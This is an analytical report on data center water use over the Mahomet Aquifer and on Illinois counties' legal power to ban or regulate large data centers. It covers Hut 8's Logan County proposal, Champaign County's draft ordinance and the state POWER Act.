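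### What the federal designation does

In 2015 the EPA named the Mahomet Aquifer a sole source aquifer, a designation for groundwater that supplies at least half of an area's drinking water and has no reasonable replacement. It supplies about 94 percent of the drinking water in its area. Champaign, Urbana, Normal, the University of Illinois and several smaller communities had petitioned for the designation in 2012.

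The designation allows the EPA to review projects that receive federal financial assistance and might contaminate the aquifer, but it does not limit pumping. If the agency finds that a project poses a significant hazard to public health, the project cannot receive the federal money. A data center with only private, state or local funding does not need this review. Hut 8's data center is privately financed, so it would be exempt whether or not it sat directly above the aquifer.

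It is uncertain whether the Logan County site lies within the area the EPA has designated for the Mahomet Aquifer. The EPA lists Logan among the 15 counties in the designated area and its surrounding review area, but its published notice does not say which townships those areas include. The agency drew the boundary from the shape of the buried valley and the thickness of the wet sand, and it keeps the maps in public libraries. Reports of the site's location also differ. Lincoln Daily News put it three miles west of Latham, while Illinois Times put it one or two miles away.

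The location matters less for Hut 8, which plans to truck in its cooling water, than for a later owner who might want a large well. Roadcap and colleagues thought northern Logan County could probably support a group of wells pumping about 15 million gallons a day, but they had too little information about eastern Logan County, where Latham is, to predict the effects there.

### Evaporation, closed loops and power plants

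Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat. In evaporative cooling, warm water from the building passes through a cooling tower, where part of it evaporates and carries the heat away. The operator must continually replace the lost water. Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) describes this method as especially common in newer, larger data centers. It estimates that US data centers consume 17 billion to 19 billion gallons of water on site each year, and projects that this will rise to between 60 billion and 110 billion gallons by 2030.

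Hut 8 proposes a closed loop, but that term does not specify how the heat leaves the building. Fans can blow outside air over pipes containing the hot liquid, which uses almost no water. The loop can also pass its heat to a cooling tower, which evaporates water from a separate supply. A county that wants to save water therefore needs to know which method a data center would use, as well as whether its loop is closed.

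A data center can circulate much more water than it consumes. IPM Newsroom reported that pumps at the University of Illinois's computing facility in Champaign have moved as much as 5,000 gallons a minute. At that rate, they would move 7.2 million gallons a day, but most of the water returns to the campus system, and only the part that evaporates or goes down the drain needs replacing.

Data centers also use water indirectly, because many power plants evaporate water for cooling. Water Foundation cites an estimate that generating the electricity US data centers used in 2023 consumed 211 billion gallons, more than eleven times what the data centers consumed directly. This water usually comes from outside the data center's neighborhood. In central Illinois, for example, the Clinton nuclear plant takes its cooling water from Clinton Lake. Power plants return most of the water they withdraw.

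Cooling with fans or mechanical chillers generally saves water but uses more electricity, particularly in hot weather. US data centers used about 176 billion kilowatt-hours in 2023, so the national estimate works out to about 1.2 gallons of water at power plants per kilowatt-hour. If dry cooling added 10 percent to the electricity use of a 500-megawatt data center, power plants would consume about 1.4 million more gallons a day, which could cancel out the water saved on site. The real figure depends on the power source, since wind turbines and solar panels need very little water. Dry cooling is still much better for someone with a well beside the data center, because the extra water is used elsewhere.

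### A 500-megawatt example

A 500-megawatt data center running at full power all day would use 12 million kilowatt-hours. The water it needs for cooling depends on how many liters it consumes per kilowatt-hour.

A common estimate for evaporative cooling is 1.8 liters of water per kilowatt-hour. Evaporating a liter removes about two thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so removing all the heat this way would take about 1.5 liters per kilowatt-hour, close to that estimate. Operators also drain some water from the cooling towers to stop minerals from building up. At 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour, the data center would use 21.6 million liters, or about 5.7 million gallons, a day.

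The average for existing data centers is lower, at 0.36 liters per kilowatt-hour, because many of them evaporate little or no water. At that rate, the same data center would use about 1.1 million gallons a day. Dividing Water Foundation's national total by the electricity use in 2023 gives 0.37 to 0.41 liters per kilowatt-hour. The Alliance for the Great Lakes, an environmental group that IPM Newsroom cited, similarly estimated that an AI data center can consume over 365 million gallons a year, or 1 million a day.

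Developers in Illinois are now promising to use much less water. The 1,800-megawatt data center that Joliet approved would use an average of 120,000 gallons a day, according to WGLT's *As McLean County weighs data centers, Joliet's massive project puts water use* (2026). At the same rate, a 500-megawatt data center would need about 33,000 gallons a day. The Joliet figure came from the company and has not been tested in operation, but it shows how much the choice of cooling can change water use.

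The table compares these amounts with the 32.4 million gallons a day that wells in the Champaign region pumped in 2005. The last column uses a rule of thumb from Roadcap and colleagues that the water level at the monitoring well near Champaign fell about 3 feet for every additional million gallons a day the region pumped.

| 500-megawatt data center | Gallons a day | Share of Champaign region's 2005 pumping | Approximate drop at the monitoring well |
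|---|---|---|---|
| Evaporative cooling, 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour | 5.7 million | 18% | 17 feet |
| Near the national average, 0.36 liters | 1.1 million | 3.5% | 3.4 feet |
| Joliet developer's rate | 33,000 | 0.1% | About an inch |
| Hut 8's estimate for Latham | 9,000 | 0.03% | Under half an inch |

The estimates assume that all the water comes from the aquifer and that computing uses all 500 megawatts. But data centers seldom run at full power continuously, and cooling equipment uses some of the electricity. Water use would also exceed the daily averages in summer, because evaporative cooling needs the most water in hot weather. Farmers irrigate at the same time, and irrigation pumping over the western part of the aquifer reached 1 billion gallons a day in July 2005.

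In Logan County, even the lower figure for evaporative cooling would be a noticeable increase in water demand. Consultants projected that all users in the county other than power plants would need 9.6 million gallons a day in 2050. A data center using 5.7 million gallons a day would add about 60 percent to that, and one using 1.1 million would add 12 percent.

### The whole aquifer and the well next door

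None of these amounts would come close to emptying the aquifer. Roadcap and colleagues projected that pumping would reach 265 million gallons a day by 2050 and that the available supply would be 2.3 times that. The Illinois State Water Survey's *Mahomet Aquifer* estimates that people could pump more than 400 million gallons a day indefinitely. One data center using 5.7 million gallons a day would take less than 1.5 percent of that.

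But almost all of the surplus in the 2011 model flows out into rivers, including the Illinois and the Sangamon, so using the whole surplus would leave those rivers without their supply from the aquifer. Whether the 2.3 figure shows that there is plenty of water therefore depends on how much less river flow would be acceptable.

Conditions in any one place can also differ greatly from the average for the whole aquifer. Pumping a well lowers the water level around it, most sharply at the well itself, creating a funnel shape that hydrologists call a cone of depression. Decades of pumping for Champaign and Urbana have created a large one. By the time of the 2011 study, the water level at its center had dropped nearly 80 feet.

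In most of the aquifer, pressure raises the water in wells above the top of the sand, and even near Champaign it still stood 50 to 100 feet above. In the study's highest-demand scenario for 2050, the level at the monitoring well falls another 31 feet but remains 55 feet above the sand. Subtracting another 17 feet for an evaporatively cooled data center would leave the level about 38 feet above the sand, so the deep sand would stay full.

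Shallower wells have less margin. The Glasford Aquifer, a patchier layer of sand above the main aquifer near Champaign, also supplies private wells. Water drains from it into the deeper sand, and part of it has already begun to dry out. Roadcap and colleagues expected the dry zone to spread by about a mile on every side by 2050, even without a data center. Some owners would have to lower their pumps. The local water company had already replaced several private wells near its own newest ones as a precaution.

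The 3-feet-per-million rule should not be applied to any particular house, because the drop depends on the distance to the pump and on the local geology. In the study's simulations of new ethanol plants, wells in Ford and Iroquois counties produced new areas of falling water levels, while wells at Pekin, at Havana and in northern Logan County lowered the level by no more than 5 feet. When the Champaign water company moved some of its pumping closer to the middle of the aquifer in 2009, the water level rose more than 2 feet around the old wells and fell only 1 foot around the new ones.

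Placing wells near a river would protect neighbors' wells, because the river would replace some of the pumped water and the cone would be smaller. The river would lose that flow, however. At the Monticello gauge, the Sangamon's flow at the end of September has stayed around 10 million gallons a day since large-scale pumping began in 1948, but Decatur's emergency wells, which are closer to the river, appear to reduce its flow when they run.

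Rick Manner of the Urbana & Champaign Sanitary District, which treats the two cities' wastewater, was less worried about the supply than many residents. In *Data Center Task Force Meeting*, a June 1 presentation to Champaign County's task force, Manner (2026) considered one to four small or mid-sized data centers and demand of 300,000 to 1 million gallons a day, roughly what the Kraft food plant uses. Even with that demand, he expected the county to draw less from the aquifer than in the 1990s, because the cities now use much less water. His conclusion fits the slow growth in household and industrial demand across the region, but it does not cover a data center as large as Hut 8's with full evaporative cooling.

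Manner also estimated that supplying cooling towers with treated wastewater would cut their use of new water by 80 percent, to about 1.1 million gallons in the 5.7-million-gallon example. However, treated wastewater from Urbana helps keep the Vermilion River flowing in droughts, and water that evaporates from a cooling tower never reaches the river. He estimated that chillers would save more than 99 percent, leaving a data center using about as much water as an office building.

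### Does Hut 8's promise hold up?

On its project page, Hut 8 rules out any daily use of water for cooling. This claim is plausible, and it implies that fans or chillers, not cooling towers, would remove the heat. Company representatives also told residents, "We have no plans to touch the [Mahomet] Aquifer," according to Lincoln Daily News' *Hut 8 holds informational meeting on proposed Logan County data center*.

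Filling the pipes for the first time would take a modest amount of water. At its Vega site in Texas, built for bitcoin mining, Hut 8 circulates 120,000 gallons of water and glycol, a type of antifreeze, through a closed loop. If the Latham data center needed ten times as much, the 1.2 million gallons would fill about 200 tanker trucks and average about 820 gallons a day over the four years before the earliest planned replacement.

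Hut 8 has not named the "water-abundant areas outside Logan County" that would supply this water. Neighboring Mason and Tazewell counties have plenty of groundwater, and much of it comes from the Mahomet Aquifer. So the trucked water could still come from the aquifer, though the amount would be too small to matter.

Employees would need a separate water supply. Hut 8 plans to dig a well for them because no municipal pipes reach the site, zoning officer Allan Green said in Springfield Business Journal's *Data center seeks zoning approval in Logan County*. If the site is over the aquifer and the well is deep enough, Hut 8 would draw from the aquifer, but the effect would be slight. A typical irrigation system on sandy soil in the western part of the aquifer averages 137,000 gallons a day over the year, about fifteen times Hut 8's maximum.

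Still, 9,000 gallons a day is a lot for an office. Hut 8 told residents that about fifty employees would be on site at a time and that the data center would use no more water than a fifty-person office building. The 9,000 gallons works out to 180 for each of those fifty people, or 45 for each of the 200 permanent employees across all shifts. Landscaping may explain some of the high figure, and the company may have left itself a margin. Logan County could reasonably ask for a lower limit.

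In Batavia, west of Chicago, city officials considered limiting another Hut 8 data center with closed-loop cooling to 1,000 gallons of water a day in drafts of the city's contract with the company, according to Shaw Local's *$500M Batavia data center could be limited to 1K gallons of water* (2025). Mayor Jeff Shielke was not concerned about the water and compared the amount to what a fire truck carries, Shaw Local (2025) reported. The data center would have about 30 employees, so the limit would allow about 33 gallons a day for each.

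The larger risk in Logan County is that the plan might change. A later owner might add cooling towers to save electricity or to run more powerful servers. Hut 8 has said the county could cap and monitor its water use through the permit. To be useful, such a condition would have to set a daily maximum for all water, require a meter and bind any later owner. It should also cover the cooling method, because a promise to use a "closed loop" would not necessarily prevent evaporation.

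Spills are a separate concern from the quantity of water. Hut 8 says licensed companies would dispose of the used cooling liquid elsewhere. According to the Prairie Research Institute, thick till protects the eastern part of the aquifer well from pollution at the surface. Protection at the Latham site would depend on the layers beneath it, which test drilling could show.

### Who controls a large well in Illinois?

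Illinois gives no agency general authority to decide how much groundwater each user may pump. Landowners may make "reasonable use" of the water under their land if they do not interfere with another landowner's reasonable use. Robert Hirschfeld, the water policy director at Prairie Rivers Network, told IPM Newsroom that the term is vague and that only a landowner, not a tenant or a town resident worried about the aquifer in general, could sue over a data center's pumping.

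A landowner who sued would have to connect the data center's pumping to the falling water level in a particular well. That would be easier near Champaign than near Latham. The Water Survey has monitored water levels around Champaign since the 1950s, when a chemical company drilled four large wells to supply its plant in Tuscola. The survey wanted to track the wells' effect on Champaign's water company. It has much less data for eastern Logan County.

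The state's Water Use Act requires advance notice of any new well likely to pump more than 100,000 gallons in a day. The local soil and water conservation district then has 30 days to review the effect on other users, with help from the state surveys, and must publish its findings, but it cannot refuse the well. The Act allows emergency limits on pumping in a few counties, but Logan and Champaign are not among them. A well for 9,000 gallons a day would not require notice to the district, though it would need the ordinary construction permit that protects wells from contamination.

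Each year, operators of large wells must also report their total pumping and the amount pumped on the busiest day to the Illinois Water Inventory Program, which the Water Survey runs. This requirement would cover a data center with its own large well but not one that buys water from a utility, since the utility reports only its own pumping. The Water Foundation estimates that municipal systems supply 97 percent of the water data centers use. In 2025 State Senator Steve Stadelman introduced a bill to make every data center in Illinois report its water and electricity use, but it died in committee.

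A city or village with its own water system can refuse to supply a data center or limit the amount in a contract, but it also has to find the water. In Minooka, southwest of Chicago, one proposed data center could use 30 percent of the village's allocated drinking water, according to Inside Climate News' *As Data Centers Proliferate Across Illinois, Communities Grapple with How to Supply*. Champaign County does not have that control because a private company, Illinois American Water, supplies Champaign and Urbana.

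That leaves counties with zoning, which gives them no general power to ration the aquifer and no control over data centers that draw on it from inside a city or village. WGLT (2026) reported that in May, McLean County, north of Logan and Champaign, was considering rules that would make data centers account for their own water and electricity use. Champaign County's task force has also been working on water rules.

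### Where the legislature did act

In 2025 Illinois lawmakers banned underground carbon dioxide storage projects above, beneath or across any federally designated sole source aquifer. The Mahomet is the only such aquifer in the state. Companies store the gas in rock far below the drinking water, but opponents feared that a leak could make the groundwater more acidic and release metals such as arsenic from the sediment.

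Under federal law, the EPA's designation would not by itself have stopped a privately funded carbon storage project. The legislature's ban used the designation to define where storage was illegal, whoever paid for the project. As state law, the ban also applies inside cities and villages, which Champaign County's temporary moratorium on carbon storage could not cover.

The legislature could use the same approach for data centers, for example by requiring a state permit for very large wells in the designated area. The case for a complete ban would be weaker than it is for carbon dioxide storage. A carbon dioxide leak might contaminate water that people have no practical way to replace, while the harm from pumping depends on the amount and location, which regulators can limit.

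The boundary also matters because a law tied to the federal designation protects only the groundwater inside the designated area. In March 2026, Champaign County had its carbon storage task force review the new helicopter maps, including what they showed about water outside that area (Champaign County, 2026).

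## Can Champaign County ban large data centers for good?

Champaign County officials say the county can't permanently ban large data centers, and they are probably right about a ban that covers every site. A developer with industrial land would have a good chance of overturning one. But the county has more legal power than officials have suggested, and it could probably keep large data centers off much of its farmland. Instead of a ban, the county is writing conditions that large data centers would have to meet outside cities and villages.

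### What officials told residents

Emily Rodriguez, the chair of the county's data center task force, told a public meeting on August 31 that "we do not have the legal authority to ban data centers," according to IPM Newsroom. Task force members said a ban would expose the county to lawsuits from developers. Prairie Rivers Network's *Next Champaign County data center task force meeting needs your input* (2026) gives the same warning and says this is why the group is working on the strongest ordinance possible.

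Dozens of residents came to the meeting, and many wanted the draft ordinance to be stricter. Gabriella DalSanto, a University of Illinois student, said it had "gaping holes" that corporations would exploit. Amanda Pankau of Prairie Rivers Network objected that the draft requires data centers to keep harm to wildlife to "a sustainable level of mortality" without explaining what level is sustainable or how the county would decide. The county took that section from its rules for wind and solar farms.

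At the county board's September 15 meeting, chair Jennifer Locke repeated that the county could not impose a ban and urged residents to press their state legislators instead. She said that no company had requested or proposed a data center in the county and that the county had none planned. IPM Newsroom reported that Locke and other board members had met in December 2025 with Clean Cloud Energy, a company that scouts for sites, and that Locke took the meeting as a "warning."

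Bottar (2026), in *Data center companies have approached Champaign County for projects in Sidney, Tolono*, reported that two other companies had contacted the zoning office about unincorporated land. ABEI Energy, a Spanish power producer, asked in May 2025 about a site outside Tolono. Nodiac, a Denver developer, asked about one outside Sidney on August 28 and September 3, less than two weeks before Locke spoke. Neither company applied, and zoning director John Hall said he didn't know how serious they were. Locke's statement was therefore correct about formal proposals but gave residents an incomplete picture of developers' interest.

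Officials also sounded more certain about the law than they could support with a written legal opinion. In June the task force was waiting for one from the state's attorney's office on what the county could do. In mid-August, board member John Farney said the board still had no opinion from the state's attorney on whether it could ban data centers. Rodriguez replied that there was "no question" it could not.

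### Does the county have the power?

The county's argument starts with its lack of home rule. State statutes do not explicitly allow a county without home rule to prohibit a legitimate business, according to CU-CitizenAccess' *Champaign County seeking legal counsel to regulate data centers* (2026).

That is true of businesses in general, but the Counties Code lets a county prohibit uses that are incompatible with the character of a zoning district. Counties routinely use this power, for example to keep factories out of residential zones. Champaign County has fifteen zoning districts, and a lawyer defending a ban could describe it as fifteen separate prohibitions, each within the county's power.

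This defense is vulnerable because the county would have to justify the prohibition in every district. It could plausibly call a million-square-foot building full of servers incompatible with farms or houses, but it would struggle to do so in a heavy industry district, where noisy buildings with large electrical equipment belong. A judge might conclude that the county was using its power over districts to outlaw an industry, a power the Code does not mention.

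Home rule would largely remove this problem. Champaign County already has an elected chief executive, Steve Summers, as a home rule county must. But state law lets a county elect an executive without adopting home rule, so the county's voters would still have to approve the broader powers.

Summers called a special board meeting for August 17 to put the home rule question on the November ballot. Several members walked out, and the meeting ended after three minutes without a quorum or any public comment, according to IPM Newsroom's *Bipartisan group of Champaign County Board members thwart vote on home rule*. Farney, who organized the walkout, said Summers had called the meeting hastily because of a deadline and that members lacked information. He also worried that home rule would make it easier for the board to raise taxes. The others who left were Republicans, except for Brett Peugh, a Democrat.

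Republicans held only six of the board's 22 seats, and at most seven members walked out. If every seat was filled, at least four others must have been absent for attendance to fall below the twelve needed. The Democrats could have held the vote if more of them had attended, although some might have voted no.

Home rule would answer the objection that the county lacks the power to ban large data centers, but a landowner could still argue that the ban was unreasonable and violated the constitutional right to due process. Illinois courts hear that argument against home rule governments too.

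### How a judge would weigh a ban

In *La Salle National Bank v. County of Cook* (1957), the Illinois Supreme Court listed six factors for deciding whether a zoning restriction is reasonable for a particular property. In *Sinclair Pipe Line Co. v. Village of Richton Park* (1960), it added the last two factors in the table. Judges presume that zoning is valid, and the owner must prove otherwise with clear and convincing evidence. No single factor decides a case, though appellate judges have often given the most weight to the first.

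The table shows how the factors apply to a total ban at two hypothetical sites in Champaign County: a working farm field and a vacant industrial lot beside a substation.

| Factor | Farm field | Vacant industrial lot |
|---|---|---|
| Existing uses and zoning nearby | Favors the county | Favors the developer |
| Loss of property value caused by the restriction | Favors the developer if data centers pay far more than farmers | Favors the developer if few other buyers want the lot |
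| How far that loss serves public health, safety and welfare | Depends mainly on water, noise and farmland | Depends mainly on water and noise |
| Public gain compared with the owner's hardship | Probably favors the county | Probably favors the developer |
| Suitability of the land for its current zoning | Favors the county, since the soil is good | Depends on demand from other industries |
| How long the land has been vacant | Favors the county, since the land is in use | Favors the developer |
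| Care the community took in planning | Favors the county if the ban follows from its studies | Favors the developer if the county's studies supported allowing data centers there |
| Community need for the proposed use | Disputed | Disputed |

The loss of value helps the developer less than it may appear to. Almost any farm field would be worth more if a data center were allowed on it, so if the lost value were enough to win, no county could protect farmland. The owner can also keep earning money from the field under the existing zoning.

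Judges use these factors when an owner challenges a restriction on a particular site. A challenge to the ban as a whole would be harder to win. In *Napleton v. Village of Hinsdale* (2008), a landowner challenged a Chicago suburb's restrictions on new banks in its business districts, but didn't base her case on the circumstances of her own property. The Illinois Supreme Court asked only whether the rules had a rational connection to a legitimate purpose, and it ruled for the village. Champaign County would therefore be more likely to lose to a developer who challenged the ban's effect on a well-chosen site.

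### Would protecting the aquifer justify it?

The obvious justification for a ban is protecting the Mahomet Aquifer, and any judge would accept protecting drinking water as a valid purpose. Heavy pumping can harm neighbors' wells, and no state agency has general authority to limit it, so a county could reasonably argue that zoning is its only tool and that it should act before a data center is running.

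Protecting the aquifer is a weaker reason to ban a data center that doesn't evaporate water. Hut 8 estimates that its Logan County project would use less water than many irrigated farms. A developer with a similar design could ask why Champaign County prohibits its building while allowing businesses that use far more water. It could also point to the county's draft ordinance, which would prohibit evaporative cooling and limit a data center's other water use. If those conditions would protect the aquifer, a ban would add little protection and burden landowners much more.

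The best answer is that the conditions might not work. A later owner might want to change the cooling system, and the county has few staff to inspect a complicated facility and can impose only small fines for violations. A ban is easy to enforce because anyone can see whether the building exists. The county could strengthen this argument by citing other harms, such as noise, strain on the power grid and loss of prime farmland. Closed-loop cooling would not solve any of those, and could make the noise worse if the operator relied on large fans.

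These reasons could justify excluding data centers from farmland and from land near houses. They are much less convincing for an industrial lot far from homes, with a strong grid connection, where a data center wouldn't need a large well. A total ban would cover that lot too, so a developer could choose it as the site for challenging the ban in court.

A moratorium avoids much of this difficulty. Mahomet Daily reported that county leaders described the April measure as a temporary planning step, not a permanent ban. The county can defend a short pause by showing that it needs time to study data centers, without proving that they would do harm on every site. Strict conditions are also easier to defend than a ban, because a developer can comply with them. But a condition that no data center could meet would be a ban in practice, and a judge could treat it as one.

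Losing in court could also leave the county worse off than if it had never tried a ban. Since the Richton Park case, an Illinois judge who finds zoning unreasonable for a site can allow the specific project the owner proposed. If Champaign County had relied on its ban and written no detailed rules, it might have little say over that project's noise, water use or distance from homes. This is a good practical reason to write the ordinance first, even if officials have overstated how clear the law is.

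A middle course would be to exclude large data centers from the agricultural districts and allow them, under strict conditions, on industrial land. That would follow the factors fairly closely, but the draft ordinance takes a different approach.

### Where the draft would allow large data centers

The latest known draft, dated August 17, is in the Champaign County Board's agenda packet for the August 31 meeting. It classifies a data center as "big" if it has at least 10,000 square feet of processing area or a power rating of at least 24 megawatts, and as ordinary otherwise. The power threshold closes the gap in the moratorium's definition.

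Hall's one-page public summary, dated August 26, gives only the 24-megawatt threshold. A building with 15,000 square feet of servers and a rating of 10 megawatts would be exempt from the new rules as summarized, but the draft itself would cover it.

The two documents also differ on where large data centers could go. The draft would allow them in the AG-2 agricultural, general business and light industry districts. The summary lists light industry and both agricultural districts, AG-1 and AG-2, but not general business. The county would need to settle this before the zoning board of appeals (ZBA) hearing, since residents in AG-1 districts would want to know whether the change affects them.

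Both versions would allow large data centers on some farmland, and the draft sets no maximum lot size on the best prime soil. Neither would allow them in the heavy industry district, and a developer who wanted to build there could fairly ask why the county considers farmland more suitable.

Every large data center would need a special use permit from the county board, so the Zoning Board of Appeals could no longer approve one alone. Any city or village within a mile and a half would receive a copy of the application and could adopt a resolution about it. A permit would expire after ten years if construction had not been authorized.

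### Distance, noise and vibration

Champaign County's draft would require a large data center's structures and equipment to stand at least 1,000 feet from the nearest main building on a neighbor's property, or 1,500 feet for rooftop chillers. The Logan County ordinance that failed in June required at least 500 feet. The Champaign draft measures the distance to the building rather than the property line, so it gives little protection to someone who owns an empty lot and plans to build a house there. A building's owner could also waive the distance, presumably for payment.

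The task force has not settled the noise limit. The draft lists two options in brackets, 45 dBA and 45 Lden. The dBA option is an ordinary decibel limit, adjusted for human hearing. Lden is a full-day average that adds 5 decibels to evening noise and 10 to nighttime noise, because people mind noise more at those hours.

For a data center that hums at the same level all day and night, these additions raise the average by about 6.4 decibels. A limit of 45 Lden would therefore hold a steady hum to about 38.6 decibels, which makes it considerably stricter than the other option, although the two numbers look the same.

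An applicant would have to model the noise with all cooling equipment at its maximum and every backup generator running. After each construction phase, a consultant chosen by the county would measure the noise, and the developer would pay $60,000 in advance toward the cost. The modeling and measurements would extend only 1,500 feet from the site, but CU-CitizenAccess reported that people can hear data centers up to a mile away.

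The draft's enforcement section still refers to the state's general noise regulations. If the county adopts its own limit, it should change that section too. Otherwise, an operator that exceeded the county's limit but met the state's could argue that the county can enforce only the state's.

The draft limits ground vibration with the formula D = K/f, where D is the largest movement allowed, in inches, f is the number of vibrations per second, and K is a constant that depends on the neighboring property. For continuous vibration, K is 0.003 next to homes, schools and hospitals and 0.008 elsewhere. Equipment that vibrates 30 times a second could move the ground beside a home by no more than one ten-thousandth of an inch. Sensors would have to monitor vibration continuously along any property line within 1,000 feet of homes, schools or hospitals.

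Backup generators would have to meet the federal government's strictest emission standard for diesel engines and could not be placed on roofs. Operators could test them only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., no more than two at a time.

### Water and power

The draft would limit cooling to closed-loop systems and prohibit evaporative coolers and open cooling towers. The prohibition matters because a closed loop alone would not rule out evaporation. Applicants would have to estimate their daily and peak water use, and operators would report their actual use to the county board's land use committee every year. The county could choose to ask for a hydrogeologist's study of the effect on nearby wells.

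The draft also limits total use to 0.2 liters of drinking-quality water per kilowatt-hour of computing. That would allow a 500-megawatt data center running at full power to use about 634,000 gallons a day, roughly 70 times Hut 8's estimate for Latham. Most of the protection would come from the prohibition on evaporation, and the numerical limit would matter mainly if the county waived that prohibition. The county could make the limit a real safeguard by lowering it or by setting a maximum in gallons for each site.

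For electricity, the developer could build on-site renewable generation with a capacity of at least half the data center's peak demand. It could also put half of that capacity elsewhere in the county or in an adjacent one. Or it could install batteries able to supply half of peak demand for 15 minutes.

For a 500-megawatt data center, the renewable option would require 250 megawatts of capacity. Solar farms commonly need five to seven acres per megawatt, so a solar farm that size could take 1,250 to 1,750 acres. Because the sun doesn't always shine, it would supply perhaps an eighth of the data center's electricity. The battery option would require only 62.5 megawatt-hours of storage, which would fit on a few acres. Most developers would presumably choose batteries, so the draft would do more for grid stability than for renewable energy.

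That may suit some farmers. Hall told the task force in June that people at a Farm Bureau meeting expected clean energy requirements to put solar panels on more prime farmland. Andrew Rehn, the task force member from Prairie Rivers Network, wanted data centers to bring new clean energy but said it did not have to be on site.

The draft would also prohibit nuclear reactors at data centers and require an independent report on whether the project would raise electric bills. It does not specify what the county board should do if the report finds that bills would rise. Rodriguez told CU-CitizenAccess that the county would have a hard time making data centers pay for their own energy and infrastructure, but that the state could do so.

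### Closing down and breaking the rules

The draft has no section on decommissioning, even though residents raised the subject at the ZBA's March hearing. It mentions decommissioning only in passing, for instance where it requires a new road repair agreement when that work begins. It does not require a removal plan or money set aside for removal. If an operator went bankrupt, the landowner or the county could be left with a huge, specialized building. The board could require a plan and funding in an individual permit, but putting both requirements in the ordinance would be safer.

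There is no section on penalties either. State law limits the county's fines to $500, and only a court can impose them. Aurora, a home rule city that the task force has used as a model, can fine a data center between $1,000 and $5,000 a day for each violation. Michelle Jett, director of administration in the county executive's office, said there were amounts that large data centers "would laugh at."

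Under the Counties Code, each week that a violation continues is a separate offense, so breaking one rule for a year could bring about $26,000 in fines. The county's better remedy is to ask a judge for an injunction, an order to stop the violation. The draft would also require an operator that exceeded the noise limit to apply for a changed permit that included the operating changes needed to comply. But it does not specify when the county board could revoke a permit, the threat a data center would take most seriously.

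Applicants can ask the county to waive any of the draft's requirements, according to CU-CitizenAccess. This helps the county legally, because a developer could avoid a rule that made no sense for an unusual site. But how well the ordinance protects residents will depend on the board that applies it.

### If the moratorium ends first

No vote on the ordinance is known as of early December 2026. IPM Newsroom reported that the task force was still working on it in mid-October. By then the county had missed the fastest schedule Prairie Rivers Network had described, which would have sent the draft to the land use committee on October 8 and to the board in November. The board that takes office on December 7, which has new members and does not include Locke, will probably cast the final vote.

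The county still has time. The moratorium took eleven weeks from its first committee vote to final passage. At that pace, the ordinance would need to reach the land use committee by early February 2027 to pass before the moratorium expires in April. A longer ordinance with more to argue about could easily take more time, and a formal protest from a municipality would raise the number of votes needed. Extending the moratorium would need its own ZBA hearing, so the board could not wait until April to decide whether to extend it.

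If the moratorium expired with nothing in its place, a developer could apply under the 2022 rules. Champaign County (2022) added three standard conditions for data centers while drafting those rules, whereas the new draft has more than thirty pages of text. A company that was ready in April could therefore gain a great deal by applying before the rules changed.

The county's only defense would be the pending ordinance doctrine. That defense would be stronger if the draft had reached a ZBA hearing than if it were still with the task force.

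### What the tax resolution can bind

On October 13 the board unanimously adopted a policy against negotiating property tax abatements, payments in place of taxes or "any other concession" to help a hyperscale data center get built. Farney supported the policy and urged other local governments to copy its wording. His support is consistent with his interest in a data center's taxes, since the policy would make a data center pay the county in full.

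The resolution covers only the county's own part of the tax bill. School districts, cities, villages and other local governments can still abate their own parts. A future county board could also repeal the resolution by an ordinary vote if a developer made an attractive offer. The resolution's main effect is political, because members who wanted to grant a tax break would first have to abandon a position the board had adopted unanimously.

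### The talks in Mahomet

Clean Cloud Energy, the company that had met with Locke, had also been talking with the village of Mahomet, northwest of Champaign, since as early as January. Opponents wrote in their *Action Guide* (2026), dated October 4, that the village had spent about ten months in secret talks about a hyperscale data center and that village staff had signed a non-disclosure agreement. A critic had described this pattern in July in CU-CitizenAccess' *While officials debate data center regulations, residents want to know* (2026), saying that developers quietly test local interest and then ask officials to sign such agreements.

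The day after the guide's date, village president Jason Tompkins announced that the talks were over. The village said that residents' concerns had played a "significant role" and that it would look for other kinds of commercial development to expand its tax base. Bottar reported that Trustee Bruce Colravy, who had publicly opposed the project, credited the opponents.

The location of the proposed site is uncertain. Village officials had discussed a data center in the village, while the opponents' guide placed it in "rural Mahomet." CU-CitizenAccess reported that a speaker at the April county board meeting said her husband, a farmer, had received notice of a proposed 313-acre data center in Mahomet. It is unclear whether that was the same project.

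County zoning stops at the village boundary, so neither the moratorium nor the proposed ordinance would govern a site inside Mahomet. If the site was on unincorporated land, the county's rules would apply unless the village took over zoning through annexation or an annexation agreement. Even if the county had home rule, under the Illinois Constitution a municipality's ordinance would prevail over a conflicting county ordinance within the municipality's territory.

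A county ban could therefore send developers to the villages, where a few trustees would decide and tax breaks would still be possible. But Leroy Schluter, a trustee in Sidney, told Bottar that officials would consider a data center inside the village only if it came with "extremely massive perks", and that residents would not support one.

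## How far does local power over data centers reach across Illinois?

Illinois counties with zoning can still refuse a large data center on unincorporated land. State law has taken away most of that power for wind farms, solar farms and battery storage, but not for data centers. Lawmakers also have not passed the statewide rules that Jennifer Locke, the chair of Champaign County's board, told residents to request. Meanwhile, counties have tried several kinds of pause, some easier to defend in court than others.

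### What the POWER Act would have changed

The main state proposal in 2026 was the POWER Act, a bill on very large data centers led by Senator Ram Villivalam of Chicago and House Majority Leader Robyn Gabel of Evanston. Hytrek (2026), in *POWER Act data center regulation won’t move forward this spring*, reports that the bill would have made data center companies pay for their own power generation and get that power from renewable sources. They would also have had to track and report their water use and send a water management plan to the State Water Survey.

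The official summary of the House version, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB5513* (2026), lists several provisions that bear on problems in Logan and Champaign counties. One bans nondisclosure agreements, which opponents said village staff had signed in Mahomet. Others cover public notice, a study of a project's cumulative environmental impact and a mandatory community benefits agreement. Hut 8 voluntarily offered Logan County a community benefits agreement, but board members doubted that the payments would last. A state mandate would guarantee an agreement, but whether a later owner had to honor it would still depend on how the county's lawyers wrote it.

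The bill would also have charged data centers an annual fee based on their peak electricity demand. Part of the money would have gone to a "Community Intervenor Compensation Fund," which, judging by its name, would have helped local groups pay for lawyers and experts in official proceedings. That might have helped in Logan County, where opponents complained that the county lacked the resources to deal with a company of Hut 8's size.

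The largest change for a county board would have been the state taking over the energy question, which Emily Rodriguez of Champaign County's task force had considered too hard for a county.

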